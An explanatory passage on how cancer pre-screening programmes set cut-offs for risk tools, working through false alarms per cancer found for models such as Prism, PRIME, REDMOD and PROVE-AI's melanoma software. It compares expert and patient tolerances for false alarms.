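In the pancreatic example, the odds against cancer are 3,332 to 1. The likelihood ratio must be above 6.7 for a threshold of 0.2% and above 33.7 for a threshold of 1%. The tool's ratio of 7.6 meets the first requirement but not the second. Solving the PPV formula with the target PPV set equal to the threshold gives the same minimum ratios.

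Kerr works through an example with breast cancers that appear between one mammogram and the next, at a rate of 0.15% in the interval she considers. She imagines a panel that agrees to pay for 500 extra mammograms, two each for 250 women, to catch one such cancer. A test meets that standard if its likelihood ratio, the share of these cancers it finds divided by its false alarm rate, is above 2.66. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore need to find only 13% of the cancers, far less than most researchers would aim for.

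A screening test for ovarian cancer must meet a much higher standard. At ages 50 to 64 the incidence is 25 per 100,000, and the definitive diagnosis requires surgery. If doctors accept nine needless operations for each cancer found, the ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate must be above 444, so a blood test that found 80% of cancers would need a specificity of at least 99.8%. In practice, only women who tested positive on the blood test and then on an ultrasound would have surgery. Kerr uses an ultrasound with a sensitivity of 75.5% and a false alarm rate of 1.8%. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, the ratio that the blood test needs drops to 10.6, and a specificity of 92.5% is enough.

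Kerr calls it a big assumption that the two tests' errors are unrelated, and evidence from UKCTOCS, a large British trial of ovarian screening, suggests that it does not hold. If the errors were unrelated, ultrasound would remove 55 of every 56 false alarms from the blood test. In the trial it removed nine in ten, according to *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection*. With that figure in Kerr's calculation, the blood test would need a specificity of about 98.6% rather than 92.5%, which means about a fifth as many false alarms. The paper's own figure is 98%, calculated from the same limit of ten operations per cancer but with a target of five, to leave a margin, and a higher assumed incidence.

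### Four ways to set a cut-off

To choose a cut-off by harm and benefit, a programme agrees a threshold probability and flags everybody above it. Others can inspect the reasoning, but few programmes have good figures for the harms, and Kerr warns that even getting people to state the ratio of harm to benefit is difficult. Programmes often use an easier method instead.

One alternative is to flag as many people as the service can handle. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, tested four models on 20,187 Swedish screening examinations. To see how well the models could pick women for an extra MRI after a clear mammogram, they set specificity at 90%, which sends about 10% of women for a scan. The best model, Transpara Risk, flagged 49.8% of the 217 interval cancers. At Kerr's rate of 0.15%, that would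 mean about 134 false alarms for each interval cancer flagged. The likelihood ratio of 5 passes Kerr's test for extra mammograms, but MRI costs more, so the panel might not accept 250 needless scans.

A capacity limit has the drawback of depending on the number of scanners rather than on the women's risk. A hospital that bought a second scanner would lower its cut-off, although nobody's risk had changed. The accepted rate of false alarms also varies between countries. Wang and colleagues also used 90% specificity when testing the models at reading mammograms, to match practice in the United States, and note that European programmes would not accept so many recalls.

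Another approach is to set the lowest acceptable PPV and find as many cancers as possible without falling below it. Osom and colleagues built a method for this and tried it on patients of a Houston clinic who had recently developed diabetes. Their rule combines age, weight change and the change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months. They considered minimum PPVs of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, equivalent to 100, 67 and 50 scans per cancer found. At 2%, the rule had a sensitivity of 77.1% when it also used information from ENDPAC, compared with 68.8% for ENDPAC alone.

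The difference of eight percentage points is less reliable than it looks, because it amounts to one or two patients in each test. The group had 32 patients with pancreatic cancer and repeatedly split them in half for training and testing, so each test used about 16.

The PPV floor is only as reliable as the assumed cancer rate. Osom and colleagues assumed that 0.44% of people with new diabetes have pancreatic cancer. At that rate, a specificity of about 83% is enough for a PPV of 2%, while the general population would require a much higher specificity. But the rate was about 0.31% among the patients in their cohort with three full years of follow-up. With the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV would then be 1.4%, and the clinic would do about 70 scans per cancer instead of 50.

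A floor on PPV also applies to the average risk of the flagged group, so a tool can meet it while flagging people whose own risk is below it. Suppose the floor is 2%, and a tool flags 1,000 people with a 3% risk of cancer and 1,000 with a 1% risk. Its PPV is 2%, which meets the floor, but scans of the second group find cancer in only 1 person in 100. A threshold probability of 2% would have excluded that group.

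The last way is to borrow a figure that an official body or expert group already uses. Kerr does this for chemotherapy after surgery for early colon cancer. Doctors routinely offer it to stage 3 patients, whose risk of recurrence without it is 30%, so she reasons that a stage 1 patient with a risk of 30% should also qualify.

For pancreatic cancer, the precedent is regular scanning of people with an inherited risk. According to *Current Approaches of Pancreatic Cancer Surveillance in High-Risk Individuals*, expert groups once reserved these scans for people with ten times the average risk, but newer guidance includes those with five times the average, or a lifetime risk of about 5%. *Hereditary Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) still gives fivefold as the usual definition. *Optimal upper gastrointestinal surveillance strategies* calls the 5% threshold arbitrary and traces it to expert consensus.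 It adds that lifetime risk depends on the age at which the calculation stops, which is 70 in many older studies.

Five times the risk in the example above is 150 cases per 100,000 people a year. People at that threshold would have about 670 needless scans for every cancer found in a year. According to *Pancreatic Cancer Surveillance and Survival of High-Risk Individuals*, 26 of 1,731 people with an inherited risk were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between 1998 and 2021 in studies that normally scanned them every year.

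The British precedent is much stricter. *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), the guideline for English doctors from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends urgent referral for symptoms with a positive predictive value of 3% or more. Few of the figures in the previous guideline were below 5%. NICE explains that the committee wanted a lower threshold so that doctors would diagnose more cancers, and settled on 3% after considering the clinical drawbacks and financial costs. The committee went below 3% for children and did not apply the threshold to simple tests that family doctors can order, such as chest X-rays. In a reply to critics, NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as pragmatic and based on consensus.

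The table converts these rules into the number of false alarms they allow for each cancer found.

| Rule | What a flag leads to | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, PPV of 10% | Surgery | 9 |
| NICE referral, PPV of 3% | Urgent referral or scan | 32 |
| New diabetes, PPV of 2% | CT or MRI | 49 |
| Highest-scoring 10% of women | Extra breast MRI | about 134 |
| Kerr's imagined panel | Two extra mammograms | 250 |
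| Five times the average pancreatic risk | Yearly scans | about 670 |

The order partly makes sense, since surgery is at the top and mammograms are near the bottom. But the thresholds for pancreatic cancer differ more than tenfold, although they lead to much the same scans. Part of the gap comes from the periods they cover, since people with an inherited risk stay at high risk for decades, while new diabetes is a warning sign for about three years. NICE's figure applies to people with symptoms, and most people assessed by a pre-screening tool have none. A developer who borrows a threshold therefore also adopts its assumptions about who is being tested and what happens next, and could make the same tool look acceptable or unacceptable by choosing a different threshold.

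### PROVE-AI, a tool set to miss very little

When a tool is used to remove care, the limit is set on how many cancers it may miss. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE, software that reads magnified photographs of skin lesions. All the patients had already agreed to a biopsy because a dermatologist suspected melanoma. The software might be used to spare some of them the procedure, so the group fixed the cut-off in advance to reach a sensitivity of 95%.

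The PROVE-AI study included 603 lesions from 435 people, and 95 of the lesions were melanomas. ADAE flagged 92 of the melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8%. It left 190 of the 508 other lesions unflagged, a specificity of 37.4%. Pham and colleagues note that if doctors followed the software automatically, they would biopsy about six in ten harmless or less dangerous lesions. That rate would be far too high for a tool that selected people for biopsy from the general population. But every patient in PROVE-AI was already going to have a biopsy, so the false alarms added none. The benefit is that the 190 unflagged lesions could have been spared one.

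The same weighing applies in reverse. At a threshold of 5%, one missed melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies. Using ADAE alone to cancel biopsies would spare 190 people a needless one and miss three melanomas, which cancel out 57 of them. The remaining 133 are equal to sparing about 22 needless biopsies per 100 lesions without missing any melanoma. Formally:

net biopsies avoided = (true negatives ÷ *n*) − (missed cancers ÷ *n*) × [(1 − *t*) ÷ *t*]

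With only 95 melanomas, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 91.1% to 98.9%. At the lower end, ADAE would miss eight or nine of the 95 melanomas, and the gain would shrink to about 5 per 100.

Of the 193 lesions that ADAE did not flag, three (1.6%) were melanomas. A patient who would have a biopsy at a 1% risk should therefore not skip it just because ADAE did not flag the lesion.

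In the study by Marchetti and colleagues, dermatologists saw the software's score and recorded what they would then do, although every lesion was biopsied regardless. They would have avoided 171 needless biopsies but left four melanomas unbiopsied, a net reduction of 15 to 20 biopsies per 100 lesions at the 5% threshold. At thresholds of 2% and above, their decisions were at least as good as biopsying every lesion. The dermatologists differed widely, and two of the five who supplied most of the lesions would still have biopsied every one. For 116 of the 175 lesions they would not have biopsied, the dermatologists chose closer monitoring or another non-invasive test, which gives a second chance to catch a melanoma.

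Most of the melanomas were also early. About half had not grown beyond the top layer of skin, and only two of the rest were at least a millimetre thick. A miss followed by a check a few months later may therefore do less harm than 19 needless biopsies, while a miss with no follow-up could do much more. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 prospective studies of melanoma software, with just over 2,500 participants, and found that the software and dermatologists performed about equally well. They rated the risk of bias as high, partly because of how the studies selected patients.

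### How many false alarms do people accept?

Experts set most of the thresholds above. Members of the public who take part in surveys tend to accept far more false alarms.

Boone and colleagues interviewed 72 patients and surveyed 50 health professionals about CT scans for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that found one more cancer in every 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each of which led to a colonoscopy. The researchers increased the number of false alarms until people switched to the standard scan. The median professional accepted 1,250 false alarms to find one extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. For finding one extra person with polyps, growths that may become cancer, the median across both groups was six false alarms. Boone and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which women accepted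 500 false alarms from mammography to avoid one missed cancer.

The patients' answer is hard to take at face value. At one perforation per 500 colonoscopies, 4,250 needless ones would injure eight or nine healthy people for each extra cancer found. The participants had heard about this risk, yet 30 of the 122 never switched back, whatever the number. When interviewers explained the harms further to people who refused to trade, about a third changed their minds. Some people may have been expressing a principle that no cancer should be missed, rather than weighing numbers. That would fit with *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, a study in which Australian patients wanted tests even for low-risk symptoms and few worried about the risks of the tests.

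A larger survey found a very different ratio. Dennison and colleagues asked 1,202 people in the UK to choose between hypothetical ways of assessing cancer risk, with half of the people choosing in the context of screening. Sensitivity mattered most to the screening group, ahead of specificity and the type of test. But they would give up one percentage point of sensitivity for a gain of 1.4 points in specificity, which seems to make a miss only slightly worse than a false alarm.

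The wording probably explains much of the gap. Participants saw how many of every 100 people assessed would wrongly hear that their risk was low, with figures between 5 and 20. Those figures are impossible for a rare cancer, because only 30 people in 100,000 have the cancer in the example above. An underestimated risk is also much vaguer than a cancer that a scan failed to find. Both surveys suggest that people care more about misses than about false alarms, but neither gives a number that a programme could put directly into the net benefit formula. Dennison and colleagues also found that people liked assessments from records or questionnaires less than blood tests. The screening group would accept five points less sensitivity to have a blood test instead, which is a drawback for tools whose main advantage is that they use existing records.

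A single ratio also hides differences in how people weigh the two errors. Pepe and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes fairly uniform costs and benefits among those tested. In the screening half of Dennison and colleagues' survey, 43% of people favoured almost any assessment, especially one they could do at home. Another 21% favoured assessments and cared much more about sensitivity than specificity. For 29%, the decision depended on accuracy and convenience, and about 7% rejected assessment altogether. In Boone and colleagues' study, the people who refused to trade were older and less educated than the rest. A committee of professionals that sets a cut-off from its own preferences would probably choose a stricter one than these patients want.

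Supporters of decision curves have a partial answer, because the curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. If a tool is the best option at every reasonable threshold, disagreement about the threshold does not matter. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a father of young children who wants to find any lethal cancer early, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. In their prostate example, using the model is better for both patients than giving everyone a biopsy, unless the father's threshold is below 2% or 3%. The tool in the pancreatic example fails this test because it helps someone who would accept 1,000 false alarms per cancer but harms someone who would accept 100, and a programme has to choose one cut-off for both.

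People whom a model adds to screening still have some choice, because they are offered a scan and can decline it. Someone who dislikes hospitals might do so, provided that the invitation states the risk honestly. People below the cut-off have no such choice, and they may not know that a model has scored them. A programme could let them ask for their score and request a scan, but their risk is lower than that of anyone the model flagged, so these scans would produce more false alarms for each cancer found.

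## How many cancers do current models find once false alarms are capped?

The clearest results for pancreatic cancer come from Prism, the neural network from Appelbaum's group. If a programme accepts about 170 false alarms for each cancer found, Prism flags 36% of the people who will be diagnosed. At 35 false alarms per cancer, close to the 32 that NICE allows for people with symptoms, it flags 17%. Most other models that read health records find a similar or smaller share, and for some the main reported result is only an AUROC.

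### Prism at five cut-offs

*A pancreatic cancer risk prediction model (Prism)* (Jia, Kundrot and colleagues, 2023) used records from 55 American health care organisations, covering 35,387 people with pancreatic cancer and 1.5 million without it, nearly all aged 40 or over. Prism predicts a diagnosis 6 to 18 months ahead, so its predictions don't use the last six months of records before a diagnosis. This gap, called an exclusion window, removes the symptoms and tests that led doctors to the cancer, as the hidden year did for CATCH-FM. QCancer, an older British score, includes recent symptoms. The review *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection* reports that its AUROC among 2.15 million primary care patients was 0.89 for men and 0.92 for women, but part of that accuracy comes from people who were already on their way to a diagnosis.

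Jia and colleagues then simulated a live programme using past records. They trained Prism on records up to April 2020, enrolled 185,932 people over the following year and scored each of them every 90 days. A cancer counted as found if Prism flagged the person at least once 6 to 18 months before diagnosis. Because the sample included all the cancers but only some of the healthy people, they corrected PPV and SIR to match the whole database. The table adds the number of false alarms per cancer found, calculated from PPV.

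| Specificity | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per cancer found | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.3% | 54.6% | 0.28% | 356 | 2.4 |
| 95.3% | 35.9% | 0.58% | 171 | 5.1 |
| 96.9% | 31.4% | 0.77% | 129 | 7.1 |
| 99.5% | 17.3% | 2.81% | 35 | 29 |
| 99.9% | 11.9% | 8.62% | 11 | 96 |

At the 95.3% cut-off, PPV is more than twice the 0.23% in the earlier pancreatic example, although sensitivity and specificity are the same. PPV is higher because Prism's results imply about 76 cancers per 100,000 people, whereas the example assumed 30 per 100,000 in a year. Part of this gap comes from Prism's longer follow-up of nearly two years.

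Jia and colleagues made the 95.3% cut-off their main result because its SIR of 5.1 matches the fivefold risk at which people with an inherited risk usually qualify for scans. They concluded that Prism could find 3.5 times as many cancers as current guidelines, which cover about 10% of patients. But that figure compares shares of two different groups, because Prism scores only people with at least 16 entries in their record over two years, among other conditions. The researchers left out 94,994 of the 132,789 people with pancreatic cancer in the database because they had too little history.

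If Prism could never score those people, it would flag about 10% of all the patients instead of 36%. The real figure is probably between the two, because a person whose record is thin on one date may have a fuller one a few months later. Flagging 10% would not find 3.5 times as many patients, but it would still be useful because most of them would not have a family history.

Jia and colleagues also identified the cancers by diagnosis codes. In veterans' records, Zheng's group found that nearly half of the patients identified by codes alone as having pancreatic cancer were wrongly labelled, and checked every case against a cancer registry instead. The error was probably smaller in Prism's data, because the people in the simulated programme had almost exactly as many cancers as national registry figures predict for their age, sex and race.

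### The thousand highest-risk veterans in a million

Zheng's group set their cut-off by the number of people flagged. They ranked everyone by predicted risk and counted the cancers among the top 1,000 to 5,000 people in each million, reasoning that a surveillance programme could afford to scan about that many. Their model is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Its input is the sequence and timing of diagnoses and prescriptions, excluding the last three months before a cancer diagnosis. The group tested it on 987,693 veterans held back from training, of whom 1,300 had pancreatic cancer.

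Over three years, the 1,000 people per million whom the model ranked at highest risk had 115 times as many pancreatic cancers as expected from their age, sex and race. For the top 5,000, the ratio was 70. The model's AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.789 for a version that used only diagnoses and 0.763 for one that used only prescriptions.

The SIR alone doesn't give the share of cancers the model found, because that also depends on how many cancers would be expected among the flagged people. If their expected risk over three years was between 0.1% and 0.2%, a guess for a mostly older, male group, the top 1,000 would include 115 to 230 of the 1,316 cancers per million in the test data, or 9% to 17%. The top 5,000 would include 27% to 53%. Finding 53% would be far better than Prism's result at the same specificity, but that figure depends on the guessed risk of 0.2%.

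Two features of the test probably make the model look better than it would in practice. For people with cancer, the group scored the last four points in the record before the hidden three months leading up to diagnosis. A health system has to score people without knowing when, or whether, they will be diagnosed. Also, only 37% of the people in the top 1,000 who developed cancer did so more than 100 days after the prediction. For the other 63%, a flag would have brought the diagnosis forward by about three months at most. The test gives little information about women, because 1,255 of its 1,300 cancers were in men.

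### PRIME and a similar model, flagging one person in a hundred

PRIME, a model published in JAMA Oncology in 2026, is much simpler. Its developers used the records of 4.9 million Americans aged 40 or over to choose 19 predictors, including pancreatitis, type 2 diabetes, smoking, a liver enzyme and blood group. They tested it on 5.6 million patients in other health systems, who developed pancreatic cancer at a rate of 54 per 100,000 a year. Its AUROC for predicting a diagnosis within three years was 0.75. People in the top 1% of predicted risk developed the cancer at about 7.6 times the rate of average-risk patients (hazard ratio 7.63).

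If "average-risk" means the average of everyone in the test, that ratio puts sensitivity at roughly 7.6%, the share of cancers found in the top 1%. Sensitivity would be lower if the comparison group left out high-risk people. At 7.63 times 54 per 100,000 a year, about 1.2% of the flagged people would develop pancreatic cancer within three years, so there would be roughly 80 false alarms for each cancer found.

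A model by Zhu and colleagues flagged the 1% of patients it ranked at highest risk and found 6.78% of the pancreatic cancers diagnosed within about three years. Its PPV was 0.65% and its AUROC was 0.742. These figures come from *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* (Makiev, Samoylenko and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 pancreatic cancer models that use health records.

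Makiev and colleagues also averaged the studies' results, and got a sensitivity of 62.2% and a specificity of 87.5%. Each study picked its own cut-off, so these averages don't describe any usable tool. The review's pooled sensitivity for neural networks is 54.6%, the same as Prism's at its loosest cut-off, but the review's table of studies lists Prism at 35.9%. With 30 cancers per 100,000 people, a model with the average sensitivity and specificity would raise about 670 false alarms for each cancer it found.

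### Records models against existing rules, for eight cancers

A model that finds 10% or 15% of cancers may still be better than the rule a health system uses now. Park and colleagues tested this with All of Us, an American research programme that collects volunteers' health records, genetic data and survey answers. For each cancer, they measured the share of people selected by an existing rule, such as carrying a risky mutation, and had a model select the same share. The model used only diagnoses recorded at least 12 months before the cancer.

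Multiplying the reported lift by the share of people selected gives the share of cancers found. The table shows the result for one rule per cancer. The results are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Cancer | Existing rule | People selected | Cancers found by the rule | Cancers found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Age 40–74 | 64% | 84% | 92% |
| Colorectal | Age 45 or over | 64% | 89% | 88% |
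| Lung | Smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Prostate | Age 55–69 | 30% | 55% | 89% |
| Liver | Hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 48% | 67% |
| Ovarian | Family history of ovarian cancer | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Pancreatic | Risky mutation | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Stomach | Family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 7% | 4% |

For bowel cancer, the model did no better than age alone. For lung cancer, it found about six or seven more of every 100 cancers than the rule based on age and smoking, although it used neither as an input. Stomach cancer had too few cases for a reliable comparison. The gains are largest where the existing rule selects very few people, as with pancreatic cancer. The model's lift there was 15.3 (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 21.2), so it might find between 10% and 21% of the cancers. At 30 cases per 100,000 people, a lift of 15.3 gives a PPV of about 0.5%.

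Some of the models' advantage is not real. Park and colleagues used the same 211,279 controls for every cancer, so the prostate cancer controls included women. A model can learn to recognise men from their diagnoses, and that alone could nearly double the lift. For breast cancer, the most influential entries included an earlier non-invasive breast cancer and the absence of a breast, even three years before the recorded diagnosis. Many of the people those entries identify would already be under a specialist's care. Family history came from the volunteers' own answers, and Park and colleagues note that people under-report it, which makes rules based on it look worse than they are.

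Park and colleagues also tried larger models that, like CATCH-FM, learn from whole patient histories before being trained to predict cancer. The best of them, MOTOR, had an AUROC of 0.845 for pancreatic cancer three years ahead, compared with 0.697 one year ahead for the simple model in the table. They did not calculate MOTOR's lift, so the size of the gain when 1% of people are selected is unknown.

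### Why a good AUROC can go with low sensitivity

The simple model for pancreatic cancer had an AUROC of 0.697 and found about 15% of cancers when it selected 1% of people. PRIME had a higher AUROC, 0.75, but found at most about 8%. The two tests used different people, but even on the same data, a model with a lower AUROC can find more cancers at a strict cut-off, because performance there has very little effect on AUROC.

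Suppose the scores of people without cancer are spread like IQ scores, with an average of 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. The scores of people with cancer are spread just as widely around an average of 120. The AUROC is then 0.83, almost the same as Prism's. A specificity of 99% requires a cut-off of 135, and only 16% of people with cancer score that high.

A typical person with cancer scores 120, higher than 91% of healthy people. This is enough for a good AUROC, which is based on comparing one person with cancer to one healthy person at a time. But in a population of 100,000, about 9,000 healthy people score above 120, and a programme that lowered its cut-off to 120 would have to scan them all. If people with cancer scored 114 on average, the AUROC would be about 0.75 and sensitivity at 99% specificity would be 8%. If they averaged 124, the AUROC would be 0.87 and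 sensitivity 23%.

Specificities above 99% take up only one-hundredth of the width of the ROC plot, so that part of the curve can contribute at most 0.01 to a model's AUROC, even if the model finds every cancer there.

Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, so AUROC is only a loose guide to sensitivity. Jia and colleagues also built a simpler version of Prism using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Its AUROC was 0.800, against 0.826 for the neural network. At a specificity of 99.9%, the simpler version found 2.9% of the cancers and the neural network found 11.9%, about four times as many. In the bell-curve example, a model with the neural network's AUROC would find about 4% at that specificity. Prism probably does better because a minority of patients with strong warning signs in their records, such as pancreatitis or a pancreatic cyst, score far above everyone else.

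The table compares the pancreatic models near the strict end. The figures marked "about" are the estimates worked out above.

| Model | Looks ahead | AUROC | People flagged | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 6–18 months | 0.826 | about 0.5% | 17% |
| Zheng's transformer | up to 3 years | 0.822 | 0.5% | about 27–53% |
| PRIME | up to 3 years | 0.75 | 1% | about 8% at most |
| Zhu's model | up to 3 years | 0.742 | 1% | 7% |
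| Park's simple model | 1 year | 0.697 | 1% | about 15% |

Oncoformer, described in the journal Cell in July 2026, is harder to assess. Its developers trained it on the records and chest X-rays of 3.67 million people in China to predict many cancers at once. Its AUROC for predicting a future cancer up to a year ahead was 0.869. In the bell-curve example, that would mean a sensitivity of about 23% at 99% specificity, but the results for Prism and its simpler version show that a real model's sensitivity can be far from such an estimate. To judge Oncoformer as a pre-screening tool, a programme would also need its sensitivity at a strict cut-off, its PPV in an ordinary population and separate results for each cancer. A flag for "some cancer" has a higher PPV than a flag for one cancer, because all cancers together are much more common, but a doctor cannot act on it without knowing which organ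 to scan.

Oncoformer had an AUROC of 0.956 for diagnosing cancer that was already present. A programme that selects people without symptoms for screening is unlikely to match that figure.

ColAI, a model for bowel cancer, scored even higher. Ahuja, Meng and Shaukat (2026), in *Identifying Patients at High Risk for Colorectal Carcinoma*, trained it on 87,825 screening colonoscopies in the NYU Langone health system in New York and tested it on another 21,957. The model uses routine blood counts, diagnoses and medicines from the year before the procedure. Its AUROC was 0.93 for cancer and 0.98 for cancer or advanced adenoma, a high-risk precancerous growth.

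A strength of the test is that everyone had a colonoscopy, so doctors looked for cancer as carefully in the unflagged people as in the flagged ones. The higher score for the wider group is surprising because adenomas seldom cause symptoms or change a blood test, so records should predict them less well than cancers. One possible explanation is that the year of data runs right up to the colonoscopy, so codes that staff enter while arranging or recording the procedure could reveal the result. Excluding the last few months of data before the colonoscopy would test this. Ahuja and colleagues want to use ColAI to reach people who have not had screening, and those people would have no such codes.

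A clinic also can't tell from an AUROC of 0.93 how many people it would have to call. Colonoscopy already has an age rule, so the useful comparison is how many more cancers the clinic would find if it invited ColAI's highest scorers first rather than the same number of overdue patients at random.

### Adding a scan: REDMOD and PANDA

If records alone cannot find many cancers without too many false alarms, a second test could remove some of the false alarms. REDMOD, from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, measures the texture of the pancreas on ordinary CT scans and is designed to find signs of cancer there before a tumour is visible. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Gut, April 2026) describes it.

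The developers tested REDMOD on 493 people, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026). The group included 63 people who had a scan before their pancreatic cancer was diagnosed and 430 controls. REDMOD found 73% of the cancers on scans taken a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while two radiologists found 38.9% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD found 68% and the radiologists 23%, according to the ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*.

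The test set included only 63 cancers, so REDMOD's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 82%. Specificity was about 81% among patients from several hospitals and 87.5% in a public dataset from the National Institutes of Health. A sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 81.3% give a likelihood ratio of 3.9, so a positive reading multiplies a person's odds of cancer by about four. Cancers made up 13% of the test set, although the paper's title describes a "low-prevalence setting". That is more than 400 times the rate in the pancreatic example, 30 per 100,000 people. At that lower rate, REDMOD on its own would raise about 850 false alarms for each cancer found.

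PANDA, which reads CT scans made without contrast dye, has much better scores on an easier task. In a 2023 Nature Medicine study of 20,530 consecutive patients, it found pancreatic lesions with a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9%. But those lesions included benign ones, and doctors could confirm them at the time. REDMOD was tested on cancers that radiologists mostly could not see on the scan. PANDA's figures therefore don't show how many cancers it would find a year or more early. The same caution applies to the pooled results for CT-reading models in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, which were a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 93% across 15 studies.

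### Prism, then REDMOD

In a two-step chain, Prism would choose who has a CT scan, REDMOD would read it, and only people flagged by both would go on to an MRI scan or endoscopic ultrasound. Prism at its main cut-off flags 35.9% of people with cancer. If the two models' errors are unrelated, REDMOD would flag 73% of those, so the chain would find 0.359 × 0.73 = 26% of the cancers. Prism also wrongly flags 4.7% of healthy people. Under the same assumption, REDMOD would flag 18.7% of those, so the chain would wrongly flag 0.88% of healthy people, a specificity of 99.1%.

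The table applies this to 100,000 people, 30 of whom will have pancreatic cancer. The last row shows Prism alone at a cut-off strict enough to match the chain's specificity. Prism's published cut-offs do not include this one, so its sensitivity of about 22% is an estimate interpolated from the published values.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Extra CT scans | Healthy people sent for MRI or ultrasound |
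|---|---|---|---|
| Prism at 95.3% specificity | 10.8 | 0 | 4,699 |
| Prism at 95.3%, then REDMOD | 7.9 | 4,709 | 879 |
| Prism at about 99.1% specificity | about 6.5 | 0 | about 900 |

The chain removes four in five of Prism's false alarms, leaving 112 for each cancer found instead of 436, but raising Prism's cut-off removes as many. Compared with raising the cut-off, adding REDMOD finds between one and two more cancers per 100,000 people and requires about 4,700 CT scans, or more than 3,000 for each extra cancer. The chain makes more sense for people who have already had a CT scan for another reason, because REDMOD can read that scan at almost no cost.

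Even this modest gain assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful. Prism's features include pancreatitis, pancreatic cysts, diabetes and abdominal pain. Pancreatitis and cysts change how the pancreas looks on a scan, and long-standing diabetes can shrink it. The healthy people Prism flags by mistake would therefore tend to have abnormal-looking pancreases, which REDMOD is also likely to misread. If REDMOD's false alarm rate among them were twice its average, the chain's specificity would fall to 98.2% and false alarms per cancer found would double to about 224. In ovarian screening, as described earlier, ultrasound removed far fewer of the blood test's false alarms than would be expected if the two tests' errors were unrelated.

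The two models might also tend to detect the same cancers, which would raise their combined sensitivity when used in sequence. If Prism tends to flag people with more advanced tumours, REDMOD may find more than 73% of those tumours. REDMOD's results give little reason to expect a large effect, since its sensitivity was 75% both 3 to 12 months and 12 to 24 months before diagnosis. Measuring either effect requires running both models on the same people.

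The Mayo group is moving towards such a chain. According to epocrates, REDMOD next needs testing in people at higher risk, such as those with unexplained weight loss and new diabetes. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) describes AI-PACED, a trial that uses new diabetes and risk scores to select people before software reads their CT scans. Ajit Goenka, who leads REDMOD, also worked on a records model for the selection step, which Varghese, Li-Han and colleagues presented in May in *Digitally enriching a screening population for pancreatic cancer using routine blood-based measures* (2026).

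### Is a small, enriched group worth scanning?

The models that raise few enough false alarms miss most cancers. *Position*, a 2025 paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, argues for using them anyway. Screening everyone for most cancers is not feasible, because cases are rare, tests are limited and money is short. But a model that reads existing records can pick out a small group with a high rate of cancer, and a health system can afford to give that group advanced tests and early treatment. The paper's example is a pancreatic cancer model trained on the same 15.9 million veterans as Zheng's. On this view, PPV and SIR are the measures that matter, because they describe the people the programme will scan.

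The argument is strongest for cancers such as pancreatic cancer, because most people aren't screened for them now and so wouldn't lose any screening if the tool missed them. Among a million people like those in the simulated programme, about 760 would develop pancreatic cancer. At its 99.5% cut-off, Prism would flag about 4,700 people, including 130 of those 760.

*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* warns against using records models in the general population because their PPVs are consistently below 1% at that population's cancer rate. This is the main objection, and it is a good reason to reject Prism's main cut-off, where PPV is 0.58%, but a weaker reason to reject the stricter cut-offs, where it is 2.8% or 8.6%. Supporters of enrichment can accept the objection and respond by flagging fewer people.

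However, flagging fewer people limits the benefit. Suppose earlier treatment raised five-year survival among all 130 flagged patients from about 12%, Zheng's figure for cancers found late, to 44%, Park and colleagues' figure for early-stage disease. About 42 more of the 760 people with the disease would then survive five years. This estimate is optimistic, because doctors would have found some of those tumours early anyway and others would already have spread by the time of the scan. If it held, there would be only about 110 scans of healthy people for each extra survivor, which would be a good result, but the outlook for most people with pancreatic cancer would not change.

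A high SIR also does not show that the flagged patients would benefit. Zheng's model worked best for people within about three months of a diagnosis, for whom a flag would change little. Park and colleagues warn that identifying people at higher risk does not necessarily help them, particularly when a cancer grows slowly. Every records model also depends on the patient having a record, so it would rarely flag people who seldom see a doctor, however high their risk.

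## Why do scores fall when a model leaves the data it was built on?

A model trained on records from one health system learns both how illness develops and how doctors there record it. Another system can record the same illness differently, and the model then usually does worse. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning models tested on outside data. Most did worse there, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of CancerRiskNet, a pancreatic cancer model built from Danish records, fell by 0.17 when researchers ran it on the records of American veterans.

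### From Denmark to American veterans

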